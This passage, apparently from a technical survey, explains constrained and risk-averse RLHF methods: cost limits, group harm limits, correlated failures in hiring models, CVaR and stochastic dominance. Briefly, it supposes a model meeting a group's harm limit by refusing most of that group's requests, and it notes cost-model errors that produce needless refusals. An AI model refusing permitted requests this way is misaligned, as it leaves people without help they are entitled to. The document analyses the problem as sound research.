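The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.50, far below zero, but the same cost model classified more than 9% of its answers as harmful. RePO reduced that share without lowering the average helpfulness score of either model. RePO was trained on the cost model that produced these harm figures, so GPT-4's ratings are a better test. GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe.

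Rectifying the cost also changes the goal to "no harmful answers", a rule about single answers. A developer who tolerates a harm rate of 1% can instead score each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. This also avoids safety compensation, because the average score is the harm rate.

#### Keeping the penalty fixed

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is above the limit. They prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty weight of 100 keeps the best policy's average cost at most 0.01 above the limit. This guarantee applies to a single policy, whereas many guarantees for methods with changing multipliers apply to an average over all the policies from training. They choose a moderate weight by experiment instead of calculating it from the theorem.

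Pandit and colleagues' method averages the costs first and then rectifies the result, so the 90 cautious answers in the example would still offset the 10 harmful ones. Their own cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, so no cost is negative, but low costs can still offset high ones. For example, with a limit of 0.2, 90 answers at 0.05 and 10 at 0.95 average 0.14 and pass. Pandit and colleagues accept this because they expect training to become brittle if the single worst answer determines the penalty.

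They also criticise the cost model in Safe RLHF. It learns partly from comparisons, so when two answers are both safe, it must still rate one as more harmful. Five answers to a prompt provide ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and the comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe. In one example, a user wanted a realistic lock-picking scene for a book, and the cost model rated an answer that recommended calling a locksmith as unsafe. A constraint can only limit what the cost model measures, so the model's errors lead to needless refusals or undetected harm.

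#### Allowing for chance

A model may also pass because the test happened to contain few difficult prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore keep some prompts out of training and use them for a final safety test. The test compares the limit with a cautious estimate of the average cost:

upper estimate = average cost + *t* × standard deviation / √(number of answers)

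The number *t* depends mainly on how much confidence the developer wants. If the upper estimate is above the limit, the method returns "no solution found" instead of a model. At 90% confidence, 25 answers with the average and spread of the earlier example give an upper estimate of about 0.07, so the model fails. With 100 such answers, the upper estimate is −0.17 and the model passes. The extra data reduces the uncertainty about the average, but a tenth of the answers are still harmful.

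In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. An algorithm that failed exactly 10% of the time would have a 4% chance of getting through 30 trials without a failure. The guarantee assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and it covers a single average across all users.

#### Applying the limit after training

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model unchanged in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. The model generates several answers, and the system returns the one with the highest value of reward − multiplier × cost. To set the multiplier, they sample answers to a small set of prompts and search for the value at which the average cost of the best policy meets the limit. This policy is a random mixture of answers because of the KL penalty. The search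 is quick because the average cost never rises as the multiplier increases.

For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave a multiplier of 0.6. Choosing among drafts in this way gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety of the methods that do not retrain the model, but Safe RLHF still did better. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, changing the multiplier made little difference. This method also limits only an average, so safety compensation remains possible. (The next section covers limits on the worst outcomes.)

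### One limit for each group

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations and 100 of them cause harm. The overall rate is 1%, which meets a limit of 1%. But if all 100 harms fall on a group that has only 500 of the conversations, that group's rate is 20%, and the overall rate is low only because everyone else's is zero. Rectifying costs does not help, because each harm already counts as 1 and no negative costs offset it.

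A developer can give each group its own limit and its own multiplier:

score of an answer = reward − multiplier for this user's group × cost

The smaller group's multiplier rises until its harm rate falls to 1%, or 5 harms in 500 conversations. The larger group's multiplier stays at zero unless its rate goes above 1%, so the limits allow up to 95 harms in the other 9,500 conversations, for the same total of 100. The limits prevent harm from being concentrated in one group, but a developer who also wants less harm overall has to lower them.

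A multiplier can enforce the US hiring rule in the same way, because it falls back towards zero once the ratio passes 0.8.

A model might meet a group's harm limit by refusing most of that group's requests. If a fifth of its full answers to the smaller group cause harm, refusing 95% of that group's requests would cut the rate of harm to 1%, but the group would get almost no help. To prevent this, the developer needs to add a constraint that sets a minimum average helpfulness for each group. If no available model can meet both limits, the multipliers keep rising, and the developer has to relax a limit or improve the model in some other way.

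#### Labels and sample sizes

Training with a limit on harm to each group requires a group label for each training conversation. The finished model does not need these labels, but without them it can treat groups differently only if their messages differ, for example in dialect.

In the hiring data that Bommasani and colleagues analysed, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. The researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, which left 772 of the 1,746 positions for the comparison of Black applicants. They expect the missing data made them underestimate the harm. Testing many positions also produces false positives, and correcting for the number of tests reduced the positions with a large, statistically significant disparity from 136 of the 772 to about 82.

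Verifying that a group's harm rate is low takes a lot of data. If the limit is 1% and a group's true rate is 2%, there is a 13% chance that 100 conversations from that group will include no harm. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a developer would need 299 conversations from the group with no harm in any of them. If the group makes up 5% of users, the developer would have to collect about 6,000 conversations in total. If a training algorithm updates its multipliers from small batches, its estimates of such a group's harm rate would be mostly zero, with an occasional large jump.

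### What group limits miss

Suppose the 500 conversations in the smaller group come from 100 people, who have five each. The 100 harms could fall on them in several ways:

| How the harms fall | Group's harm rate | People harmed at least twice | People harmed all five times | Sum of each person's harms, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once on each person | 20% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| At random | 20% | about 26 | about 0.03 | about 180 |
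| Always on the same 20 people | 20% | 20 | 20 | 500 |

A group limit treats all three cases alike. Smaller groups would help only if the developer knew in advance what the 20 people had in common. Otherwise, telling the cases apart requires records that link each person's conversations.

With such records, a developer can treat all of one person's conversations as one long episode and use an expected constraint to limit a measure of harm over the whole record. If that measure counted the people who are harmed at least twice, the last case would look better than chance, because that case concentrates the harm on fewer people. Squaring each person's number of harms ranks the cases more sensibly, because each additional harm to the same person adds more to the measure than the one before.

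Safe RLHF is far from this because Dai and colleagues trained on single exchanges and left longer conversations to future work. Linking records also creates the privacy problems described earlier.

#### Shared data and shared models

A person may also meet several systems, each of which satisfies its own constraints. If the systems are trained on similar data, they may all fail the same people. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues tested this with US census records. They trained simple models to predict whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The three models learned either from the same people's records or from three separate samples of the same size.

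Sharing the records generally made all the models more likely, relative to chance, to fail the same person. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this, because error rates were nearly identical with and without sharing. The effect was much stronger for individuals than for racial groups, whose ratio of actual to expected failures stayed close to 1. An audit by race could therefore miss people whom every model fails.

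Building systems on the same large pre-trained model had less consistent effects. For images of faces, systems that started from a shared model failed the same people less often than systems trained from scratch. For text, failures overlapped most when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a final layer on top. The amount of sharing alone therefore does not predict how much failures overlap.

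#### Improvements that help the people already served

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three employers and ten excellent candidates. Each employer wrongly rejects two. If they all reject the same two, those candidates get no job offers, but if they reject different candidates, everyone gets at least one. Every employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so a limit on each employer's error rate would allow both cases or neither.

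Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon that classified text, speech and facial expressions. On one set of spoken commands, three systems were wrong 22%, 26% and 47% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on about 2.7% of recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%. In all eleven datasets, systems failed together more often than independent errors would predict. The comparison does not correct for the possibility that some recordings are hard for any system, but the researchers had no difficulty labelling the examples they inspected.

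When one system improved from one year to the next, only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases where the other two systems failed, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. In one comparison, Amazon's system corrected 303 errors, none of them on cases that both competitors had got wrong. Lowering a system's average error rate may therefore do little for people whom every system fails.

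### Hiring with similar models

In the hiring study, Bommasani and colleagues found 42 screening models that the vendor used for more than one employer. Someone who applied to two employers that shared a model might think they had two chances, but both applications would get the same score. To find out whether some people would fail everywhere, the researchers had the vendor run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them.

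Applying to 495 jobs is unrealistic, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic range of applications. Applicants needed to apply to 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected from every one below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

For comparison, the researchers looked at an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies, in which applicants were rejected everywhere about as often as expected by chance. This suggests that a shared vendor matters, but the comparison is imperfect because the experimenters had designed their fictional applicants to be about equally appealing, which made the same ones less likely to be rejected repeatedly.

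Using language models from different companies may not restore independent decisions. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested models from ten providers before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model chose between two fictional job applicants, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other person. If the models were independent and equally likely to favor either applicant, this would happen about 1% of the time.

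| Share of applicants excluded | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least affected demographic group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most affected demographic group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Better judgment may explain some of this agreement. After post-training, the models' choices depended more on how well an applicant's skills, degree and past jobs matched the position, and careful recruiters would also agree with each other more often than careless ones. But this does not explain the differences between demographic groups, because all versions of an applicant had the same qualifications. Age mattered most, with eight of the ten models becoming less favourable to older applicants after post-training. Exclusion averaged 20.1% for the older groups and 14.5% for the younger ones. For one family of models with published intermediate versions, the change came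 mainly from training on example answers, before any reinforcement learning.

The simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* suggests that relying on a single model is even worse. Exclusion was far higher when every firm used the same model than when firms chose different models, even if one company made them all. Employers don't necessarily benefit from sharing an algorithm either. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that when many firms adopt the same one, the average quality of their decisions can fall even if it is more accurate than what each firm used before.

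An applicant can be rejected by every firm without injustice, since there may be more applicants than jobs, and some applicants may lack a required qualification. A limit of zero on universal rejections would therefore make no sense in hiring. It might be more reasonable to limit how far they exceed the number that chance and qualifications predict, but no single firm can calculate that excess, because it does not see its competitors' rejections. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators measure how closely different firms' biases match, and that firms build their own post-training data instead of relying on the same public datasets.

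## What does distributional reinforcement learning add?

A model can meet a limit on average harm and still give a few terrible answers, provided most of its answers are harmless. Distributional reinforcement learning seems useful for finding those few because it estimates how likely each possible return is, not just the average. It can help a developer protect the worst-served users, but it does little for variety in outputs or fairness between groups.

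### Learning the whole spread

Methods of this kind start from a simple identity:

return from now on = reward for this step + return from the next situation

Ordinary methods use the Bellman equation, which applies the identity to averages, while distributional methods apply it to whole distributions, using the distributional Bellman equation. Suppose a step earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the return after it is 0 or 10, also with equal probability. If the two are independent, the total is 0, 1, 10 or 11, each with 25% probability. An ordinary method would store only the average, 5.5.

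The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so practical methods store a fixed number of points from the distribution. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a limit on the resulting error that grows with the square of the number of steps and shrinks in proportion to the number of points. In their 70-step test with 1,000 points, the actual error was about half that limit.

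The return distribution is the spread of scores for one episode drawn at random, not the pattern across answers or users. It matches the pattern across users only if each user has exactly one episode and the return measures how much that user benefited. In that case, a 10% chance of a return below 3 means that about 10% of users get less than 3.

If users come back, the match breaks down, because the spread does not show whether harm keeps falling on the same people.

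### The worst-served tenth

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share of returns. The developer chooses the share, called α (alpha). With 100 users and an α of 10%, CVaR is the average score of the ten worst-served users.

Suppose two versions of a chatbot each have 100 users, who have one conversation apiece. In version A, 5 users score 0, 10 score 2 and 85 score 9. In version B, 10 users score 5 and 90 score 7. Version A has the higher average, 7.85 compared with 6.8. CVaR, here the average score of the worst-served tenth, is 1 for version A, because its ten worst-served users are the five who score 0 and five of those who score 2. For version B it is 5. A developer who cares most about the worst-served tenth therefore prefers B, and can make this comparison without group labels.

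CVaR can also be written as a maximum over thresholds *b*, where *X* is a user's score and E means the average over users:

CVaR = the highest value, over all *b*, of *b* − E[max(*b* − *X*, 0)] / α

The term max(*b* − *X*, 0) is a user's shortfall, the amount by which their score falls below the threshold. For version A, the formula gives:

| Threshold *b* | Average shortfall | *b* − average shortfall / 0.1 |
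|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1.15 | −2.5 |

The maximum is 1, which is the CVaR. Raising *b* slightly raises the first term by the same amount, and it raises the shortfall of each user below *b* by that amount too. The expression therefore changes at a rate of 1 − (share of users below *b*)/α. It rises while that share is less than α and falls once the share is greater, so it is largest when *b* is the score that separates the worst-scoring fraction α of users from the rest.

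At that threshold, only users among the worst α have a shortfall, and the average shortfall over all users is α × (*b* − the worst users' average score). Dividing this by α and subtracting the result from *b* gives the worst users' average score. Users who score exactly *b* have no shortfall, so it doesn't matter how many of them we count among the worst.

### A per-episode reward for the worst off

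Once *b* is fixed, each episode has its own score:

reward = *b* − max(*b* − *X*, 0) / α

This depends only on the episode. With *b* at 6 and α at 10%, a user who scores 9 contributes 6, one who scores 5 contributes −4, and one who scores 0 contributes −54. Version A averages −1 and version B averages 5, so ordinary training would choose B.

With the wrong threshold, training can choose the version with the lower CVaR. At a threshold of 9, version A averages −2.5 and version B averages −13, because 90 of B's users now count as falling short, so training would choose A. A policy's CVaR is the maximum of its average reward over all thresholds, so its average at any one threshold is at most its CVaR. The right threshold is the one at which the best achievable average is highest. That average equals the highest CVaR any policy can reach, so a policy that achieves it must have that CVaR.

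A per-episode reward can thus single out policies with the best CVaR, but it can't rank all policies by CVaR. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample, shown here with slightly different numbers. Let α be one half. A policy that always scores 1 has a CVaR of 1, which is better than the CVaR of 0 for a policy that scores 0 or 3 with equal probability. Now replace half of each policy's episodes with ones that score 3. The first policy's worst half still averages 1, but the second policy now scores 0 only a quarter of the time, so its worst half averages 1.5 and it ranks higher. This reversal violates the independence axiom, which any ranking by the average of a fixed per-episode reward satisfies.

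#### Why variety is harder

Variety can require ranking a mixture, such as an even split of doctors, above each of its parts. Neither an average of fixed scores nor CVaR can do this. For each threshold, the CVaR formula is linear in the probabilities, and CVaR is the maximum over all thresholds, so a mixture's CVaR is at most the average of its parts' CVaRs. For example, if users go to version A or version B at random, the worst-served tenth average 2.25, which is below 3, the midpoint of the two versions' CVaRs.

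Random assignment can improve fairness between groups, as it can variety. Randomly assigning users to the two chatbots that each favoured one group raised the lower group average from 3 to 6. But if every user scores either 9 or 3, random assignment leaves the CVaR of the worst half at 3, because half the users still score 3.

#### Finding the threshold

Nobody knows the right threshold before training, because it depends on how well the best policy serves its users. A developer can train with several thresholds and compare the results, or adjust the threshold during training, which means the reward function changes as the policy learns.

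Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to constraints in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. Once the thresholds are fixed, a problem with limits on bad outcomes becomes an ordinary constrained problem with altered rewards. They apply CVaR to the rewards of individual steps instead of the total return, so one disastrous step counts even if the rest of the episode makes up for it. For a chatbot answer with a single score, the per-step reward and the total return are the same.

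### What planning backwards can optimise

The standard way to solve tasks with many steps is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end and chooses the best action in each situation, given the choices already made for later situations. Distributional methods carry much more information through this process, but that may not let them optimise many more objectives.

Marthe and colleagues studied tasks of fixed length without discounting. They proved that, even with perfect knowledge of every distribution, dynamic programming is guaranteed to optimise an objective exactly only if the objective has two properties. One of these is essentially the independence axiom, which CVaR violates.

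The second requires that adding the same amount to every outcome never reverses a preference, because a method that plans backwards doesn't take into account the reward the agent has already collected. The square-root curve from an earlier section fails this requirement. It ranks a certain 5 above an even chance of 11 or nothing. But for someone who already has 100, it ranks the gamble higher, because the certain option scores √105, or 10.25, and the gamble averages 10.27.

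Among objectives that vary continuously with the distribution, only the average and the exponential utilities have both properties (apart from rescaled versions that rank policies identically). An exponential utility is:

value = (1/λ) × log(E[exp(λ × return)])

A negative λ penalises risk, and a positive λ rewards it. With λ at −0.1, the gamble is worth about 4.06, less than the certain 5. Adding 100 to every outcome raises both values by 100, so the preference stays the same.

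Ordinary dynamic programming can already optimise the average and the exponential utilities, so learning the full distribution doesn't extend the range of objectives that can be optimised. It does let a developer estimate the CVaR of a finished policy, even if the method cannot find the policy with the best CVaR. Marthe and colleagues also note that distributional methods often learn more stably and explore better when they use neural networks for estimation, which can improve the average return.

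### Adding the reward so far

The second property fails because the method ignores past rewards. Ávila Pires and colleagues record them in a number called the stock, which they add to the state. Without discounting, the stock is a starting value plus all the reward collected so far. With discounting, they also rescale it at each step. Earlier researchers had used the same technique for CVaR, and Ávila Pires and colleagues combine it with distributional dynamic programming to cover a wider class of goals.

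The starting value can set a target. Suppose each apple earns 1 and the objective is to finish with a stock as close to zero as possible. An agent should then collect three apples if it starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. For CVaR, the starting stock is minus the threshold *b*, and the objective is to minimize the average shortfall below zero. The stock then shows at every step how far the episode is from the threshold. A search over starting values finds a suitable *b*.

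For tasks of fixed length without discounting, Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that this method can optimise the average of any function of the return. It can also optimise a few objectives that are not averages, such as one that gives a policy 1 if its return is never negative and 0 otherwise.

Distributional reinforcement learning cannot match a target distribution. Suppose the target is a return of 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Always getting 0 and always getting 1 are equally far from this target, but an even mixture of them matches it perfectly. If a story about a woman doctor earns 1 and a story about a man doctor earns 0, the target is an even split between the two. The return now records the doctor's gender, but the method still fails for the same reason as a fixed reward.

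For discounted tasks with no fixed end, the guarantees require the objective to change by a limited amount when the distribution changes slightly. Only averages of suitable functions of the return meet all the conditions. It is still unknown whether the limit on how much the objective changes is necessary, or whether the method can optimise anything else in such tasks.

#### Experiments on grids and Pong

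Ávila Pires and colleagues built a learning agent on these principles and tested it on grids of 16 squares. A single agent, given different starting stocks, produced returns close to each of eight targets. It averaged 6.95 for a target of 7 and −7.87 for a target of −8.

Another grid offered a safe reward of 1 or a reward of 3 behind squares that carried a penalty of 2 half the time. When α was small the agent took the safe reward, and as α grew it chose the larger one more often. It sometimes collected nothing, which is a poor result at any level of caution. Errors in its estimated distributions probably caused this, and they also affected the choice of threshold.

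They also trained an agent to reach chosen scores in the video game Pong, with games cut to 25 seconds. It averaged 1.90 for a target of 2 and −3.97 for a target of −4. For a target of 4 it averaged only 2.26, probably because it had seen too few high-scoring games. These results depended on reusing recorded play with different starting stocks, much as FairQCM generated extra examples from one doughnut.

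### Training language models on their worst answers

A chatbot's answer usually gets one score at the end, so a developer can estimate the spread of returns by sampling answers and scoring them, without a distributional Bellman equation. The choice of objective is the part of distributional reinforcement learning that carries over to language models.

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) train a model on the worst-scoring part of each batch. Doing this from the start would leave the model with too few good answers to learn from, so they begin with a model already trained on positive examples, use whole batches at first, and then gradually discard the better-scoring episodes.

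They tested this on two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, which had to complete film reviews positively and continue hostile comments without toxic language. With GPT-2, the method scored higher than standard RLHF on film reviews and one set of hostile comments, and the gains were clearest on the most negative prompts. One review called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved". This scored 0.69, compared with −1.50 under standard RLHF, although the finished review contradicts itself.

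Because each batch contains many prompts, its worst episodes come largely from the hardest prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the tail as the worst share of possible answers to *each* prompt, then averages over prompts. If every answer to one prompt scores 2 and every answer to another scores 8, the objective is 5 at any α, and a one-point improvement on either prompt counts equally. This guards against an unlucky answer but gives no priority to people whose requests always get poor answers.

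Liu and colleagues use the threshold formula directly. A second network predicts the threshold for each prompt and each α, and learns alongside the language model. The model also receives α as an input, so an operator can choose a level of caution without retraining. The table gives the average score of the worst answers from Pythia-70M, a very small model, with higher scores better:

| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
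|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, α of 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Earlier method, α of 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| One model with adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model matched or slightly beat both specialists, though it had not trained at either 20% or 80%. On safety, the model trained for the worst 10% also did well on the worst 80%, so caution reduced performance almost not at all. The film review results suggest a trade-off, but those scores varied by about 0.2 between training runs, so the smaller differences mean little. A separate language model used as a judge gave broadly similar results, but no people judged the answers.

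### Comparing costs in sorted order

CVaR requires the developer to choose one share of bad outcomes. Stochastic dominance avoids this choice by comparing whole distributions. Suppose we take equally large samples of two models' costs and sort each from lowest to highest. The first model's costs are stochastically smaller if each one is no higher than the cost in the same position on the second model's list.

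Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, build a training method called RAD on this idea. They sort the costs of answers from the trained model and the reference model, measure the gap at each position, and set negative gaps to zero. They then require the average gap to be at least 10. Weights can make the gaps among the highest costs count more.

The comparison is a case of optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty for moving values. For numbers on a line, pairing them in sorted order achieves this minimum. RAD uses a smoothed version, which lets the training algorithm calculate how a small change in the model would affect the gaps. Igor Melnyk and colleagues had already used optimal transport to align language models in 2024. Their method applied dominance to rewards and assumed a particular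 formula for them, whereas RAD applies it to costs and needs only samples.

RAD's constraint is weaker than true dominance because it counts only improvements. Suppose it requires an average improvement of 10, and the reference model's sorted costs on four answers are −2, −1, 1 and 2, while the new model's are −50, −1, 1 and 20. The lowest cost improves by 48, which averages 12 over the four positions, so the new model passes. Yet its worst cost is ten times higher, and its average cost has fallen by only 7.5. With equal weights, any model that lowers the average cost by 10 also passes, so the constraint is never stricter than the corresponding limit on average cost. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the intended measure of risk improves by the full required amount if no position gets worse, and they report that such deterioration typically shrinks towards zero during training.

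They compared RAD with Safe RLHF on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters. The cost model used in training judged the share of safe answers. GPT-4o-mini compared answers to HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to provoke harm:

| Method | Safe answers | HarmBench wins against Safe RLHF | HarmBench losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
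| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, only the 10% highest costs | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, weights that rise gradually with cost | 96% | 30% | 21% |
| RAD, weights concentrated near the 90th percentile | 88% | 40% | 32% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, as expected from the algebra, and the benefit came from emphasising high costs. Each figure averages three training runs, and some of the HarmBench figures varied by 7 to 17 points between runs. The advantage of the gradually rising weights was more consistent across runs.

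The version trained on the 10% highest costs had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but the cost model classified fewer of its answers as harmful. A limit on the average cost would therefore have favored Safe RLHF. The reward model also more often rated Safe RLHF's answers as more helpful. In their later method for choosing among drafts, Chittepu and colleagues again limited the average cost.

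Sorting also discards which user had each outcome. If the old model harms one tenth of users and a new model harms a different tenth exactly as badly, the two sorted lists are identical.
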